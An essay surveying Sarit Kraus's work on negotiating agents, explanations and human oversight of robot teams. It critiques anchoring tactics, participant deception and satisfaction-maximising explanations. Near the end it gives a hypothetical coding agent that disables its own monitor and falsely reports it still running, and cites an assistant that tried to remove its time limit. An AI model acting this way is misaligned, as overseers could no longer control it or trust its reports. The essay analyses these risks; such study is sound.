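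The case against the anchoring offer is that NegoChat's designers chose it partly for its effect on people's judgement. Two human negotiators can anchor each other, but an employer's low offer does not anchor a program that calculates the value of each deal. A company could also test thousands of opening offers and keep those that shift settlements the most. NegoChat's designers did not do this, and the results do not show how much people lost because of the anchor. NegoChat also differed from the earlier agent in accepting partial agreements and negotiating issue by issue, and either change could explain the result.

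Kraus offered the agent to young people as a way to practise salary negotiations. Someone practising loses nothing by settling badly and may learn to resist an anchor. There is some evidence that this kind of practice works. Lin, Gal and colleagues, including Kraus, studied it with hundreds of people and reported their findings in *Training with automated agents improves people's behavior in negotiation and coordination tasks*. But a trainee can only learn to recognise the tactic if the agent explains it afterwards. The training purpose also doesn't justify using the same program in a real negotiation, where the anchor would cost the other side money.

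### Telling people they face a machine

According to accounts of the cross-cultural experiments, the experimenters told participants they were negotiating with a human, and participants believed it. Gal and colleagues report that all the participants in the PURB study played the agent "but were told they would be playing another person". Ethics boards at the institutions involved approved the deception, and the team revealed it to participants in a debriefing. Participants received a fixed payment, $20 in the United States and $15 in Lebanon, so nobody lost money by trusting the agent.

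Haim and colleagues also told participants that they would play people, to match the conditions under which the team had collected its earlier data. Ethics boards approved this study too. PAL made only offers that appeared in its training data, so that it would seem more human.

The deception had a good scientific reason. If people behave differently towards machines, telling them they were playing one would have made those games hard to compare with games between people. But it also limits what the results can show about an agent that identifies itself. PAL's high scores depended on people sending chips to a partner they thought was human. People might trust a known machine less, or more if they expect programs to keep promises. No public statement by Kraus has turned up on whether agents outside the laboratory should identify themselves.

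In the European Union, the law now settles that question for most commercial agents. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used to detect or investigate crime. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's exemption for systems built solely for research would probably cover experiments like these, leaving ethics boards to decide whether to allow deception.

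American rules vary by state. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Utah's 2024 law generally requires a business to tell customers they are talking to AI if they ask, with stricter duties for some licensed professions. An agent selling a used car would have to identify itself as AI from the start in the EU, could not pose as a human to deceive a buyer in California, and would usually have to identify itself in Utah only if the buyer asked.

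None of these provisions requires the agent to disclose whose interests it serves. An employer's salary agent could announce that it is an AI, as Article 50 requires, and then open with an offer chosen to lower the candidate's expectations. It would not have to tell her what it was built to maximise.

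## Explanation, trust and human oversight

People who know they are dealing with a machine may still not know why it made a particular decision. Kraus has written more directly about explaining decisions than about manipulation or disclosure. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019), Kraus, Azaria and colleagues argue that explanations are especially important when a system makes one decision for several people who want different things. The paper, which won a best paper award at the 2020 AAAI conference, proposes a research programme and reports no experiments.

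### Explaining a decision to the people it affects

Most research on explanation concerns systems with an agreed aim. For example, a patient may not understand how a program reads a scan, but everyone involved wants a correct reading. By contrast, a system that assigns shared rides or sets a school timetable has to balance people's competing wishes. These people often don't know what the others asked for or how much weight the system gave those requests, so an explanation has to cover other people's preferences too.

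In the paper's main example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice. His ride takes 30 minutes and costs $25, and he is annoyed that the taxi drops Alice off first. One column of the table lists what Kraus and colleagues suggest the system could tell him, and the other two are an interpretation.

| What the system could tell Bob | Why it might satisfy him | What he learns about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's stop is on his route and adds 5 minutes | The order costs him little | Roughly where she is going |
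| Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to her trip | The order is fair | How long she would be delayed |
| Alice is paying $30 | He has no reason to envy her fare | What she pays |
| Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late | Her need is more urgent | Her job and working hours |
| Sharing saves him $10 | He is better off than riding alone | Nothing |

Comparing 5 minutes with 15 raises the question of fairness. In economics, envy means preferring someone else's outcome to your own. Learning Alice's fare may reassure Bob, but Alice might be less pleased to learn that he pays $5 less for a longer ride.

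Privacy limits what the system should reveal. In a second example, Bob and Alice teach in the same classroom. Bob has to stay until 4 pm, an hour later than he would like, because Alice cannot teach after 2 pm. Kraus and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the system should tell Bob the reason and whether it matters if the two are friends or have never met.

They propose building such explanations in two stages. The system first produces several candidates from the factors behind the decision, other people's relevant preferences, and ideas such as fairness. A model trained on people's reactions then predicts how much each candidate would raise this user's satisfaction, and the system sends the one with the highest prediction.

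The authors note that this resembles the design of the group's persuasion agent. For explanations in a conversation, they suggest the same kind of planning under uncertainty about the user's beliefs. The system would predict how each statement will change the user's attitude to the decision.

### Satisfying explanations and real reasons

An explanation chosen this way can be true and still leave out the real reason. Suppose, as an invented variation, that the taxi company always drops off the higher-paying passenger first. The system could truthfully tell Bob that he is saving $10 and that Alice has a class at 8 am. Either fact would probably please him more than the company's rule, so a system that maximises satisfaction would not mention the rule, and Bob would have no chance to object to it.

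One way to check an explanation is to change the fact it cites and see whether the decision changes. If Alice had no class, the taxi would still drop her first, so the class was not the reason. If she were paying $20, it would drop Bob first.

Kraus and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They assume that the system gives only true explanations, and they list truthfulness and "the ethical aspect of concealing some of the information" among the issues to consider. They do not say what the system should do when the real reason would make the user less satisfied. A designer could require every explanation to include a factor that, if different, would have changed the decision, and use predicted satisfaction only to choose among explanations that meet this requirement. The designer would sometimes have to allow an exception to protect Alice's privacy.

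A later paper that Kraus co-wrote, *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), uses a method that stays closer to the real reasons for a decision. A contrastive explanation tells a person why the system chose its solution instead of what they wanted. The system finds the best solution that gives the person what they wanted, then shows what would get worse. Bob would see that dropping him first saves him 5 minutes but delays Alice by 15. If the system were ranking passengers by fare, the comparison should show that too, provided the explanation covered everything the system was optimising.

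In the user study, these explanations raised satisfaction more than a baseline explanation did, although satisfaction stayed low. They also reduced people's desire to complain. That is good if the decision was fair and the complaint would have come from a misunderstanding, but companies also learn from complaints that their rules are unfair. A stronger test would include both fair and unfair decisions and measure whether the explanations helped people tell them apart.

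The group is continuing in this direction with a grant for "Personalized and Adaptive XAI" (explainable AI), which Kraus's curriculum vitae lists as running from 2024 to 2027. Personalising an explanation can make it easier to understand, but two passengers in the same taxi could then hear different accounts of one decision.

### Advice from language models

A designer who writes an agent's goal can, in principle, disclose it, but language models can favour some options without anyone intending it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models favour AI itself when giving advice.

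They asked 11 models for the top five options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, using 100 questions that did not mention AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. They call this prominence rather than bias because there is no correct rate at which AI should appear. They also note that their questions asked for the best options at the moment, wording that other researchers have found makes models recommend AI more often.

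The other tests compared the models' estimates with official American records. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers swapped only the job titles within matched pairs, an AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. Models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

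Trabelsi and colleagues warn that such advice can narrow the options people look into when deciding what to study, which career to follow or where to invest, and that inflated salary estimates can distort pay negotiations. These warnings are among the clearest statements on the ethics of advice in any paper Kraus has co-written. The experiments measured the models' answers, so they do not show how many people change their plans as a result.

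Explanations may not help much here. A model can support each recommendation with true statements about the growth of AI, and it would give Bob a plausible answer every time he asked "why this and not that?" The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers with outside records, which an individual user is unlikely to do.

### One operator and ten robots

At Oxford, Kraus's main example of human oversight was a study in which one person ran ten search robots with help from an advising agent. The robots were cheap and often got into trouble. They ran out of battery, lost their connection or, as Kraus told the audience, drove into the ladies' room near her lab and struggled to get out. A person could easily rescue one robot but was soon overwhelmed by ten.

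*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that advised the operator of a team of robots. The robots searched for green objects, which stood in for things like victims, flames or weapons. The agent recommended one action at a time, such as freeing a stuck robot, checking a possible find or spreading the robots out. It chose each action by estimating how long the operator would take over it and how soon the team would then find its next object. Operators could ignore the advice or switch the agent off. They earned money for each object they found but nothing for following advice.

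Each participant did the task twice, a week apart, once with the agent and once without. Half of them started with the agent.

| Setting | Participants | Minutes | Objects hidden | Found without agent | Found with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real office floor | 12 | 15 | 20 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Simulated office floor | 16 | 40 | 40 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Simulated factory yard | 16 | 40 | 40 | 30.1 | 34.1 |

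The published figures match the 7 and 14 that Kraus gave in the lecture, but that doubling comes from the 12 people who used real robots. The gains in simulation were 21% and 13%. Operators in the simulations already found at least three quarters of the objects without help, which left less room to improve. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people were also more stressed with real robots, because some were afraid of damaging them.

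Kraus added that the agent had helped everyone who came to the lab. Across the three settings, 40 of the 44 participants found more objects with it. Her remark may still be true of the 12 people in the physical trial, since the paper does not specify which settings the four exceptions were in.

### Which decisions stay with a person

Kraus said in the lecture that people want a human to confirm that a robot has found a green ball and not, for example, a green box. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect people to keep performing some functions because humans can understand the wider implications of decisions, other people's intentions and "ethical responsibilities".

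In the study, the robots chose their routes and reported possible finds, the agent ranked the tasks that needed attention, and the operator did the tasks. The operator made the final decision about each object but let the agent decide much of what to look at first. In a real rescue, a victim whose alert stayed low in the ranking could wait a long time for someone to confirm it.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, tested a successor to an earlier advising agent with six simulated drones. The agent offered operators up to three suggestions at once, and they found 20% more targets with it than without it. A person had to approve each suspected target, because image recognition can mistake rocks and branches for people and miss real victims. Operators could also act on information the agent could not interpret, such as intelligence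 messages about where victims might be.

Some of the agent's suggestions affected human oversight. A drone alerts the operator only if the image software's confidence that it has seen a target is above a threshold, which the agent can recommend raising. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but the operator is never alerted to a real victim detected with less confidence than that. Operators adjusted the search settings, which include this threshold and the drones' speed and height, an average of 6.75 times with the agent and 2.25 times without it. They found more targets overall with the agent, so the changes did not seem to do harm in this experiment. Where a missed victim is much worse than a false alarm, designers could cap the threshold that the agent can recommend.

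### When operators follow the advice

Operators in the search study followed more than 95% of the advice, and none of them turned the agent off. In the 2015 conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues wrote that this suggested the agent had gained the operators' trust. These results do not show whether the operators were checking the advice. Suppose five of an agent's 100 recommendations are mistaken, and the operator follows 95. The operator may have caught all five mistakes, but an operator who rejected five recommendations at random would probably still follow four or five of the mistakes.

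In a warehouse experiment in the 2017 paper, operators packed orders that ten simulated robots brought to them. One agent looked one step ahead when choosing its advice, and another looked two steps ahead. Computer science students packed 25 of 26 orders with the second agent and 23.8 with the first, but they followed only 80.6% of the second agent's advice, compared with 91.6% of the first's. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people may not have understood advice that depended on a later step.

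If so, a short explanation might have helped, but people's willingness to follow advice was a poor guide to its quality. Students from other subjects followed more than 98% of the advice, whether it came from the two-step agent or from a three-step agent that helped them pack more. The paper says these students may have relied on the advice because they were less technical, or because their set of orders was harder.

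The most worrying result comes from data the team collected to train the agents. Thirty students used a simple adviser that listed tasks in the order they came up. They earned one shekel for each order they packed and half a shekel for each piece of advice they followed. They followed all the advice and packed fewer than 8 orders on average. People who later worked without an adviser packed 22.

The comparison suggests that a reward for compliance can make people follow advice that hurts their main task. An employer who disciplines staff for overruling software would create a similar incentive. The comparison does not show that people naturally follow bad advice, because the payment encouraged obedience and the later group had practised a week earlier.

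In an abstract that appears in Robohub's *HRI 2020 keynote Ayanna Howard*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard wrote that people sometimes trust the decisions of intelligent systems too much, which is troubling in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Researchers could test fairly easily whether operators trust Kraus's agents too much by inserting wrong advice at a known rate and counting how often operators reject it. The search, warehouse and drone experiments measured whether the agents improved results but did not include such a test.

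### Kraus and the debate on AI risk

The panel behind the 2016 Stanford report, which included Kraus, found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon. This judgement was collective and came before language models that can write code and carry out long tasks on their own, so it is weak evidence of what Kraus thinks about them.

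Kraus served on the two Israeli committees on accelerating AI, which suggests that she wants the technology to advance but does not show which safeguards she favoured. Her 2024 AAAI keynote, *Smart Advice*, returned to her long-standing subject of agents that advise people. The warning about social and ethical values in the abstract of her 2023 IJCAI keynote is more relevant to human oversight, because it is a reason to leave decisions about such values to people.

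The robot studies assume a cooperative agent with the same goal as the operator, so the main threats to oversight are overload and inattention. In the search study, the agent could recommend only seven kinds of action, none of which removed the operator's power to reject a find. This limit is a strong safeguard, but it is hard to reproduce in an agent that can write code and change the systems it runs on.

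Suppose an agent of that kind is told to make a program run faster. It switches off the software that monitors the agent's actions, because that software slows the program down, and then reports that the monitoring is still on. The operator cannot rely on the agent's account of what it did. Measuring the operator's workload or how often they accept advice, as the robot studies did, would not reveal the problem either.

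In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) begin with agents that may act in unexpected ways, such as an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove its strict time limit. They call for agents to check with a person before high-stakes decisions, for records of what agents do, for ways to put mistakes right, and for tests in which people deliberately try to make an agent misbehave. Kraus's search robots already met the first demand, since a person confirmed each find. The records and tests would matter more for an agent that might avoid checking with a person.

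Gabriel and colleagues also disagree with the 2020 explanation paper about what an agent should aim for. They write that agents should not aim only at "short-term, potentially sycophantic, preference satisfaction", and that relationships with agents should respect people's autonomy and support their long-term flourishing. Kraus and colleagues say that explanations should take long-term satisfaction into account, but satisfaction is still the goal. Bob could be satisfied for years with a taxi service that always puts higher-paying passengers first if he doesn't know that it does so.
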